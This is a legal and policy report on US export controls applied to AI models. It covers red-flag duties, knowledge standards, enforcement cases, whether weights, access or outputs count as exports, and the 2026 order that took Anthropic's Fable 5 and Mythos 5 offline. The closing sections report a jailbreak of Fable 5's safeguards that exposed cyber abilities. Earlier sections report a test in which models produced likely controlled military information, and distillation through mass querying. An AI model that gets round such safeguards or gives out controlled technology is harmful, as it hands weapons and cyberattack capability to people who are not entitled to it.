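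BIS received 18 comments, nine of them from associations. Many commenters thought the new definition was a real change, and some said BIS had given no reason for it. Several predicted that few firms would use the safe harbour, since applying for a licence would be simpler and probably faster. BIS withdrew the whole proposal in October 2006, concluding that it would neither clarify the public's responsibilities nor make the rules more effective (Federal Register, 2006). Exporters therefore kept the older definition and got no safe harbour. An exporter that cannot resolve a red flag can still apply for a licence or ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

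### Newer red flags

BIS did lengthen the list of red flags later, mainly for semiconductors. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs counted eight new ones in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule published that December. Several concern a customer's connections and history more than the details of a single order:

- A distributor with no factory orders chipmaking equipment that suppliers normally customise or install for the end user.
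- A new customer shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, or wants something that the supplier designed for a customer now on the list.
- Someone asks for maintenance on an item that a third party has altered for a more advanced use, one that would normally need a licence.
- A chip plant that claims to make only older chips has a bridge or tunnel to a building where advanced production takes place.

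In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added a red flag for cloud providers. It applied when a provider helped to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a company that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, outside the United States and a group of allied countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. The customer's nationality and the size of the job were enough to raise the red flag, even if the customer did nothing odd, so it worked like a compulsory check on a whole class of customers. BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, which ended the licence requirement behind the red flag.

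Separate guidance from May 2025 lists red flags for the diversion of AI chips, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In September 2025, BIS added a broader red flag about ownership. An exporter that knew a foreign party had an owner on the Entity List had to find out the size of that owner's share, or obtain a licence if it could not. BIS suspended this provision for a year in November 2025.

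### Letters that warn a supplier

BIS can also tell a company about a risk that the company could not have discovered from its own orders. A supplier-list letter names foreign parties that may be diverting goods, whether or not the recipient has dealt with them. In March 2024, BIS began sending companies lists of firms that, according to commercial trade data, had been diverting goods to Russia. The goods fell into 50 product categories that Russia wanted for its weapons programmes. A recipient should closely examine any transaction with the named firms for red flags.

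Under Project Guardian, BIS asks a company to look out for a particular party or for inquiries about a particular item. If the company receives a matching order, BIS asks it to refuse or suspend the order and contact an enforcement office. BIS sends a red-flag letter to warn a company that an existing customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item the company sold it before. Before shipping again, the company needs positive evidence that the customer has stopped, and it should keep detailed records of how it checked.

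Unlike an is-informed letter, none of these three communications creates a licence requirement. They affect what the recipient knows, so a company can hardly claim ignorance about a customer that BIS has warned it about. If it ships without resolving the warning, BIS will treat that as an aggravating factor. A company that gives BIS information in response to a Guardian request earns credit in any later case, even one about unrelated conduct.

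Public warnings may have a similar but weaker effect. Carlson and Huneke list eight sets of government red flags and advisories that BIS could use as evidence that an exporter understood the risk of evasion. But a general warning about Iranian drone parts is much weaker evidence about a particular buyer than a letter naming that buyer. The letters work best where the government has data that suppliers lack. Trade databases record many shipments of physical goods, but they have no comparable records of who is using an AI model remotely.

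### How BIS proves what a company knew

The case against Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells chip design tools, shows how BIS uses a company's own files. BIS (2025) announced that in July 2025 Cadence admitted 56 violations in selling or lending about $45.3 million of hardware, software and technology to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List since February 2015 because it used US components in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work. Until September 2020, it bought from Cadence's Chinese subsidiary under another name, Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Cadence needed a licence because the university was on the Entity List, not because of a catch-all clause, but BIS used the same definition of knowledge to show that Cadence had reason to know who the real customer was.

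BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* gives evidence from several departments:

- The customer database had an address for CSCC that did not exist but closely matched one on the university's campus.
- In May 2015, an employee in China told colleagues by email to be careful about the customer's name because the subject was "too sensitive".
- Sales staff requested training invitations for CSCC personnel, and the letters named the university.
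- Engineers supervised an installation at the university. One technician described the site they visited as a "military based campus".
- A regional vice president wrote in 2016 that CSCC worked on the TianHe supercomputer, the university's best-known machine.
- Finance staff had reviewed CSCC's credit since 2011 without ever obtaining its accounts. In April 2020, a credit manager noted that there was almost nothing about the company on the internet. A finance vice president suggested relying on its payment history, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

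BIS combined what different employees knew and attributed the result to the company, so it did not need to find one employee who knew all of this. The Export Law Blog, commenting on another case, objects that neither the definition nor the section on violations specifies when a company, as opposed to an employee, knows something. Because Cadence settled with BIS, the order did not test this objection. The order also refers to circumstances that should have led Cadence to investigate further, which sounds more like a test of carelessness than of awareness. The May 2015 email would probably meet either test, but the credit review alone might meet only the carelessness test.

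In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no forbidden end use or end user was involved, but kept selling. A change in the rules on military end users later led Cadence's US lawyers to check more thoroughly. They found the red flags in September 2020 and stopped sales to CSCC. Cadence then agreed to move CSCC's contracts and products to Phytium, a chip designer that one employee called "the same customer". This led to two more charges, because the EAR also prohibit dealing in an item knowing that an earlier violation has occurred in connection with it.

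BIS brought three further charges because gaps in Cadence's systems let other blacklisted customers download software after Cadence had cut them off. BIS brought these charges under a provision that does not require knowledge, and did not allege that Cadence knew about the downloads.

The BIS penalty was about $95.3 million, roughly twice the value of the sales to CSCC. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty in a criminal case. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) puts the combined penalties and forfeiture at more than $140.6 million.

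A government letter can make such a case easier to prove. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle allegations that they had re-exported chipmaking equipment to a restricted Chinese company. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that BIS cited evidence of active evasion after it sent an is-informed letter in 2020. In its annual report, BIS calls the settlement its second-largest stand-alone penalty.

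### Export checks and bank checks

Banks use the term "know your customer" for a much broader duty than exporters have. A US bank must verify the identity of every customer who opens an account, understand the customer relationship well enough to recognise unusual activity, and report certain suspicious transactions to the government. An exporter has no general duty to investigate a customer who raises no red flags, and it may turn a suspicious customer away without telling BIS.

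In practice, many exporters check every customer's name, because a sale to a listed party may be illegal. In the BIS training slides *Know Your Customer Resources*, Kawasaki, Telesco and Bolz tell exporters to ask first whether the customer is on a government list, then whether the transaction makes sense and whether there are any red flags. A name check finds only names the government has already listed. CSCC would have passed one until June 2022, when BIS listed it as an alias for the university.

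The bank model costs more and burdens many harmless customers, but it creates a record before anything looks wrong, so an investigator can later trace who opened an account. The export model spares ordinary buyers that burden, but it depends heavily on a supplier noticing something odd.

For advanced chips, BIS has moved closer to the bank model. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, unless the designer is approved or authorised or they can overcome the presumption in another permitted way. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome for some foreign designers. That rule also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to check their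 customers thoroughly, including who owns or controls them. Under a presumption like this, a factory that learns nothing about a designer still needs a licence wherever the controlled chip would need one.

### The incentive not to look

A supplier whose duty depends on what it knows can gain by knowing less. Suppose a company has 100 customers, one of whom is buying for a weapons programme. A proper check costs $200 per customer and each sale earns $10,000. Checking everyone costs $20,000, and refusing the bad customer costs another $10,000. If the penalty for the bad sale is $1 million, the company saves money by not checking if the chance that BIS both discovers the sale and proves knowledge is below 3%. A company that has never asked any questions may think the chance is that low.

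The Cadence case shows how checking a customer can create liability for the supplier. Once Cadence's lawyers had found the links between CSCC and the university, moving the same products to Phytium became much harder to defend. A company with weaker checks might have kept selling while knowing less about the customer. But Cadence's checks also ended five years of illegal sales, and most of the evidence against the company came from people who had not set out to investigate the customer.

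The rule on deliberate avoidance is the main response to this problem. If a supplier tells staff not to ask or ignores a red flag, BIS can treat that avoidance as evidence of knowledge. The rule works well against a company that chose not to follow up a warning, but less well against one that never set up a way to receive them. Under the guidance, a firm should not block information that comes to it "in the normal course of business", but it is not generally required to collect more.

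A case from 2026 suggests that BIS can be lenient with a company that lacks a compliance system. KPMG (2026) report that a US manufacturer sold about $400,000 of brushes for chipmaking to two blacklisted Chinese companies through distributors. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* explains that the manufacturer knew where the brushes were going but not that it needed a licence, which BIS attributed to the company's lack of formal compliance policies. BIS suspended the entire $1.7 million penalty for a year and will waive it if the company commits no further violations. BIS may have been lenient for other reasons, since the company admitted the conduct and stopped the sales when BIS told it about the rule. Even so, a small competitor could conclude that it doesn't need a compliance department until BIS contacts it.

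Such companies often depend on the government for training. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) says that official training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Powers's *Mind the Gap* (2026) also finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry.

It is hard to measure how many suppliers avoid looking. When BIS prepared its 2004 proposal, it could identify only 149 organisations that had applied during 2003 for licences required because of what they knew about an end use or end user. That may mean few weapons buyers approached US suppliers, suppliers refused doubtful orders, or many suppliers never noticed that an order was doubtful.

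### A developer with no logs or no direct customers

The same knowledge test applies to the controls on support by US persons, so it matters to a US developer of a hosted AI model even if remote access is not an export. A developer that stopped logging users' requests and deleted its existing logs after staff found weapons questions would look like it was self-blinding. One that never kept logs because hospitals and law firms wanted confidentiality has a legitimate reason and has not cut off any existing flow of information. The EAR require exporters to keep certain records, such as correspondence and shipping documents, but it is doubtful that this obliges a developer to record everything users type.

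It is harder to determine what a developer knows if an automatic filter scans each request for signs of weapons work, blocks the dangerous ones and deletes the text without alerting an employee. The EAR's definition of knowledge concerns what a person is aware of, and the guidance attributes employees' knowledge to their firm. Neither specifies whether a warning that only software has processed counts as the firm's knowledge. BIS could argue that a developer which built such a filter and kept the results from its staff had deliberately avoided the facts. That argument would be weaker if the developer reviewed the blocked requests in aggregate and suspended accounts that repeatedly triggered the filter. A developer with no filter would have even less information, so the rule could again favour the company that had done less.

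Selling only through deployers creates a different gap, because a developer that supplies a model to a deployer with a million customers usually knows none of them. Exyte and the brush manufacturer were both liable for goods that reached the end user through other companies, but each knew who the end user was. The red flag about distributors was written for chipmaking equipment and covers items that suppliers normally customise or install for the end user. By analogy, it could apply to a developer that fine-tunes a model for a reseller's unnamed client, but it fits a standard model much less well.

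An independent business customer is not an employee, so the deployer's knowledge would not automatically count as the developer's. The deployer would have its own duties if it supplied an export or was a US person supporting a weapons programme. A foreign deployer of a foreign-made product built on the model might have neither duty. The developer could require deployers by contract to report suspicious users, but each report would give the developer knowledge and a duty to respond. A developer that asked for no reports could rely on the deployer's assurances until it learned of a red flag some other way.

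## What counts as a transfer: weights, access and outputs

Most export duties apply to transfers, so what a developer knows about a customer usually matters only if the developer transfers something. The transfer is obvious when a manufacturer ships a freeze-dryer abroad. But if someone in Nairobi types a question into a chatbot that runs on a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only an answer comes back. With a model, the thing transferred could be the weights, remote access to the running model, or the answer. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, observes that the regulations cover the release of a file but are awkward to apply to a model that responds in real time.

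Not every transfer needs a licence. Model weights are no longer on the control list, so most uses of a hosted model would not need a licence even if each use counted as an export. But the definition of a transfer affects what BIS could restrict with a letter or a new rule, and which company would have to comply. It does not affect the controls on US persons, which cover help to a weapons programme whether or not anyone transfers an item.

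The EAR define an export mainly as sending or taking an item out of the United States. A release reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, for example by letting that person read it. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. A release inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export", to whichever country most recently made that person a citizen or permanent resident. A laboratory in Boston that shows controlled design files to a visiting engineer from India has exported them to India, even though the files never left the building.

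### The weights

Model weights fit export law better than access or outputs do. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods, defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. As SIPRI explains, this information can be blueprints, formulae, tables or models, so it could include a trained AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are "the actual technology item itself".

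Weights also resemble software, since a computer uses them to run the model. Emailing them to a customer abroad is an export whether they count as software or technology, but the distinction matters inside the United States. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read) but not object code (the form that a computer executes). Giving weights to a foreign employee in California is therefore a deemed export if they are technology, but not if they are more like object code. BIS classified weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

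A control on weights would hardly affect the users of a hosted model, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. Rozenshtein points out that it would mainly affect the developer's staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. The developer might then have to exclude some of the researchers it needs to fix the flaw that worried the government.

Such a control largely excludes open-weight models, because the EAR generally do not apply to published material. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, information counts as published if it is publicly available without restrictions on its further dissemination, for example on a website open to everyone. A developer that lets anyone download and share its weights therefore probably needs no licence, whatever the model can do. If the developer gives the weights only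 to approved researchers who promise not to pass them on, it has not published them. Sending them to a researcher abroad is then an export, so the developer has more duties than if it had taken the less cautious step of releasing them to everyone.

Just Security gives two reasons for excluding public information from export controls: controlling it would be futile, and it would restrict legitimate research and debate. Futility is a good reason not to control weights that are already on the internet, but a weak one just before release, when the developer can still keep them private. Protecting research and debate is a stronger reason at that point, although it was easier to accept for scientific papers than for model weights, which can do skilled work for anyone who runs them.

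The exclusion covers only what someone has published. If a US firm fine-tunes open weights for a customer and keeps the result private, the exclusion doesn't cover the new weights. If the firm then sends them abroad, the firm, not the original developer, is the exporter.

Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion for published software might even have helped Anthropic with its hosted models. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that access is not a release, because giving users access would not publish a model they never received. The argument works better as a reply to the government. If every session does release the model, a developer that opened a model to the general public may have released it to everyone, although terms that restrict sharing could still defeat the exclusion. A model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a selected group, would not qualify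 in either case.

### Access to the running model

BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service, not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of hosted software. A company could let people abroad use a program on its US server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

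Suppose a US company hosts a program that calculates stress in bridges, and an engineer in Jakarta enters the dimensions of a beam and reads the result. Under BIS's traditional view, the company has exported nothing, but it would export the program if it let the engineer download it. A user of a hosted AI model is in much the same position, sending a prompt and receiving text without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

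In its 2016 rule on the meaning of "release", BIS likewise explained, according to the Harvard Law Review, that a person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received the technology in it. Theoretical or potential access is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. A visitor who walks past a chipmaking machine learns little about how to build one, and a person who chats with a model learns even less about its weights. On this view, a foreign student in Boston can use a hosted model without any deemed export.

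The main counter-argument concerns distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. A rival laboratory could do this by sending a hosted model a massive number of questions. According to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department is likely to argue that this risk makes access equivalent to release. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss the risk, because it has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models by querying them systematically.

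Harvard Law Review replies that the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer it, slowly and with difficulty, into something like the source code. If handing over a program is not a release despite the possibility of laborious extraction, it is hard to see why giving access to a model that the user never receives should be one.

This reply works better for foreign users inside the United States than for users abroad, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports and sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. For the user in Nairobi, a developer would have to rely on BIS's traditional view of hosted software. That view rests largely on advisory opinions, which BIS can reconsider more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

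The reply also barely addresses the case of a customer who has actually distilled a model. That customer has gained something valuable, so the access was more than potential. But the new model has its own weights, and it imitates the original's behaviour without revealing the original's weights. "Release" refers to revealing technology, so applying it to distillation would stretch the term. It would be a much greater stretch to call every prompt a release because a few customers distil, since a single homework question transfers almost none of the model's ability.

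Some members of Congress have proposed dealing with distillation separately. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on an October bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop guidance to counter foreign distillation of US models. Such guidance could focus on querying campaigns without changing the legal status of an ordinary chat.

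The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since restricted one kind of remote access, mainly through controls on hardware. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the November rule on AI chips aims to align protections on remote access with controls on physical shipment. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. A person who only chats with a hosted model uses far less computing power than the rule's threshold.

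One provision comes close to controlling the service itself. Data centres that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese or other restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions", even if they have no plans to ship anything. Morrison Foerster says that several assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments are contestable.

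A government can control a service directly if it has a law that covers services. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia extend to certain cloud-based services. But those sanctions were issued under a different statute, which also prohibits controls on "informational materials". BIS cannot simply use the Treasury's reading of that statute to broaden the meaning of "release" in the EAR.

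### The answer as controlled technology

Treating a model's answer as the export avoids the dispute over access, because the answer clearly reaches the user. The EAR define technology by its content, as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Just Security argues that it makes no difference whether an engineer wrote the information or a model generated it. The same applies to "technical data" under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military items. A missile guidance schematic, for example, is equally dangerous whether it comes from a leaked document or a chatbot.

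The Law Reform Institute tested whether models could produce controlled information. Working with an ITAR expert who had previously assessed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR rules, it asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of military items. It did not try to get round the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, and it kept the categories secret so that others could not copy the method. The test makes it plausible that models can produce controlled information, but it does not show that a weapons engineer could rely on it. An incorrect design might not even count as "necessary" for producing the item.

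Many answers would fall outside the controls because they repeat published facts, but Just Security gives reasons why others would not. A model can combine scattered sources or extrapolate beyond them. For example, three published papers might describe a heat treatment for a controlled alloy without giving the right temperature, and a model might produce new information by working out the temperature from their data. The answer also doesn't become published merely because the model is open to the public, since the model writes it for one person. And some sources that satisfy the EAR's test for published information fail the ITAR's narrower test.

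How much this theory covers depends on how strictly BIS reads the control list. Under the "required" test that SIPRI describes, a general explanation of radar would not be controlled, but detailed instructions for achieving a listed radar's range might be. The theory is also a weak basis for restricting a whole model. Harvard Law Review argues that answers a model has not yet given are only potential technology, and BIS has concluded that potential access is not a release.

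If a closed model's answer is controlled, Just Security concludes that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access, because that company controls what the model sends and a foreign user only receives it. Civil liability for an unauthorised export can be strict, meaning that it does not depend on knowledge or intent, so the company would not automatically escape liability if a user tricked the model into answering. Strict liability is much harsher than the catch-all clauses, which depend on what the supplier knows.

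Export rules assume that a supplier knows what it is sending and to whom, and neither assumption holds for a chatbot. Deciding whether technical information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient. In Just Security's example, the same information may go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, may be a deemed export if a South African receives it in the United States, and may be prohibited altogether for a Russian in Russia. A model has to answer within seconds, and the user can often lie about both nationality and location.

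A developer could block every subject that the controls touch, but those subjects include much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing. Honest engineers would lose a useful tool, and some could switch to Chinese models without comparable restrictions. For these reasons, and because no filter will catch every controlled answer, Just Security recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones elsewhere. Developers could then meet the duty, though BIS would have to decide which subjects matter most and tell them.

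The problem is easier to manage inside a developer's own offices. Foreign employees may use unreleased models that are more capable and have fewer safeguards, and a controlled answer from one of these models could be a deemed export. But the developer knows who its employees are, so it can log their sessions, screen them and limit their access, as universities and defence contractors already do under technology control plans.

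### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered making remote access a separate category alongside exports. The *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683) would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could write rules requiring licences after informing Congress, without needing its approval, but the bill itself would not require a licence for anything.

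The House text is broad enough to cover hosted models. It applies to any item under US jurisdiction, listed or not, which probably includes model weights on a US server. It also covers any foreign person who connects from a different location from the item. A foreign student in Boston who uses a model hosted in Virginia would be covered, and no one would need to show that anything had been released to the student.

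The bill's standard of fault is less clear. The bill defines remote access as access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Grammatically, this phrase describes the foreign person's access, but carelessness makes more sense as a description of a provider that failed to check its customers. If BIS applied the phrase to providers, they could have a duty to ask questions even without a red flag. The bill would not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability.

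A narrower version was already before the Senate. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), numbered S. 3519, was the work of two Republican and two Democratic senators. The two texts would treat a hosted model very differently:

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Any item under US jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people connected with certain countries of concern, including China |
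| Location of the user | Anywhere other than where the item is | Outside the United States |
| Service | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure only |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Duration | No end date | Ten years |

Cloud infrastructure means rented computing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. A chatbot is a finished product, so the Senate bill would not normally cover its users. Most hosted models would also fall outside the bill because BIS has removed model weights from the control list. The bill would cover a Chinese company that rents listed chips in another country to train a model, but not one that sends questions to an American model.

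The House debate suggests that many members were thinking about chips. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, argued that someone who cannot buy a technology should not be able to rent it. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington, gave the example of a Chinese firm renting advanced chips in an overseas data centre. He also told the House that the definition covered foreign persons "of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. That limit is in the Senate bill but not in the text the House was about to pass.

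The House passed H.R. 2683 by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. That page and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* both list the bill's current stage as referral to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, so it is not law.

The bill's passage through the House is still relevant to existing law. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls as written do not apply to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that they traditionally have not. A court might not give this much weight, because members voting for a new power in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018. But the government would have to explain why the House voted to create a power that BIS supposedly already had.

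### One request and three possible exporters

Suppose a US developer hosts a model in Virginia, and a company in Portugal sells an engineering assistant built on it. A customer in Kenya asks the assistant how to make a listed component for a chemical plant. The answer contains unpublished technology that needs a licence for export to Kenya. Nobody involved is working on a weapon, and nobody at the developer or the deployer reads the exchange.

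| If the transfer is | US developer | Portuguese deployer | Kenyan user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No duty while the weights stay in Virginia; may need a licence to send a copy to Portugal | No duty while it only calls the developer's server; may need a licence to pass on a copy | No duty without a copy |
| Access to the model | May need a licence to serve the deployer, and perhaps the deployer's customers | May need a licence if it runs the model itself | Usually none, though BIS could bar the user from access |
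| The answer | Needs a licence if it is the exporter to Kenya | May need a licence to pass the answer to Kenya | May need a licence to send the answer to another country |

If the weights are what counts as the transfer, the duty falls on whoever hands over a copy. That party can carry it out fairly easily, because it knows it is sending a file and usually knows the recipient. But under this definition, the Kenyan request involves no export, however dangerous the answer is.

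If providing access counts as the transfer, the duty falls on whoever runs the server. The developer can cut off the Portuguese company at once, but may not know that the Kenyan customer exists. BIS's November rule on chips covers computing power that a data centre provides "directly or indirectly". A similar phrase in a rule on models would make the developer responsible for its customers' customers, and the developer would then need the deployer to identify them. If the deployer had its own copy of the weights in Portugal, the deployer would be providing the access. The US government could then enforce the duty against the deployer only if US law still covered that copy.

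Treating the answer as the transfer places the duty closest to the harm, but it can divide the duty among several parties. The developer controls the server, so there is a strong case for treating it as the exporter. But the deployer chose to offer engineering advice and may know that its customer is in Kenya. If the deployer receives the answer in Portugal and forwards it to the customer, US rules may treat this as a re-export, which is a transfer of a US item from one foreign country to another. Just Security assumes that one company both develops and deploys the model, so its conclusion about who the exporter is does not settle how to divide the duty here.

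The user can also become an exporter. If an engineer in Ohio had asked the same question and emailed the answer to a factory in Kenya, the engineer or their employer would have exported it, just as if they had sent a drawing. The engineer would at least know where the email was going, but might not suspect that a chatbot's answer was controlled.

Fewer people have a duty when the model is open-weight. If the Kenyan customer downloads published weights and runs them on a computer in Nairobi, the developer has made no controlled transfer and provides no access. The answer appears on the customer's machine without crossing a border, so no one exports it unless the customer sends it to someone else. Even then, US law may not cover information that a computer in Kenya produced.

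## Licence requirements by government letter and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

A catch-all clause does not stop a sale if the supplier honestly doesn't know what the customer intends. In that case, the US government can send the particular company an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for a transaction that didn't previously need one. If BIS learned that the trading company in the lathe example was buying for a missile laboratory, it could write to the Ohio firm and require a licence for any sale to that customer. The firm would then have to apply for a licence or refuse the order, even if it thought BIS was wrong.

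The letter imposes the licence requirement regardless of what the company knows, so BIS doesn't have to prove later what the company knew about the end use. BIS can also keep its intelligence secret, because the company only needs the customer's name to comply.

The requirement takes effect at once. Agencies often publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it, but a letter avoids this delay, Rozenshtein explains. Officials can also issue a letter without much of the review inside government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that letters do not necessarily go through the same process, S&P Global (2026) reported.

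### Letters about chips and chipmaking equipment

The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letters required licences for dealings with specific companies that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The department does not publish the letters, but it often follows them with public restrictions. In August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia that two of its most advanced AI chips needed a licence for China and Russia, and in October BIS published a rule that covered such chips from any maker. A public proposal in August would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up.

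The letter to Nvidia covered every buyer in two countries, so it was already broader than a warning about one customer. But Nvidia could hold back shipments to those countries without working out the nationality of everyone who might use its chips.

### From launch to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were poor well before June 2026. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. (A federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), but Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals panel allowed it to exclude Claude from its supply chain.)

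Officials were also uneasy about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the administration approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. *The Washington Post* reported that one addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5.

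Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers. Officials sent Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

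A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

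The requirement applied to a nurse in Toronto, an Indian student in Boston and many of Anthropic's own engineers. US citizens and permanent residents could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably identify them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people register for such services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location with a virtual private network. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

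### Partial approval and withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials over the following days, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

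On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he referred to BIS's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented". Frenkel and Swanson report that Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

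| Date | Who could legally use the models without a licence under the letters | Who had access in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone, since there was no letter yet | The public for Fable 5; a small group of partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | US citizens and permanent residents | No customers |
| 26 June | US citizens and permanent residents; also, for Mythos 5 only, foreign employees of listed organisations and of Anthropic | Listed organisations for Mythos 5, as Anthropic restored their access; no customers for Fable 5 |
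| 30 June | Everyone | From 1 July, the public for Fable 5; approved partners for Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing, share information about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company was still coordinating with officials about which further partners should receive Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

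### The dispute over the risk

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side the day after the shutdown. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, and was not acting because of earlier quarrels. He considered the bypass serious because it made a cyberweapon usable.

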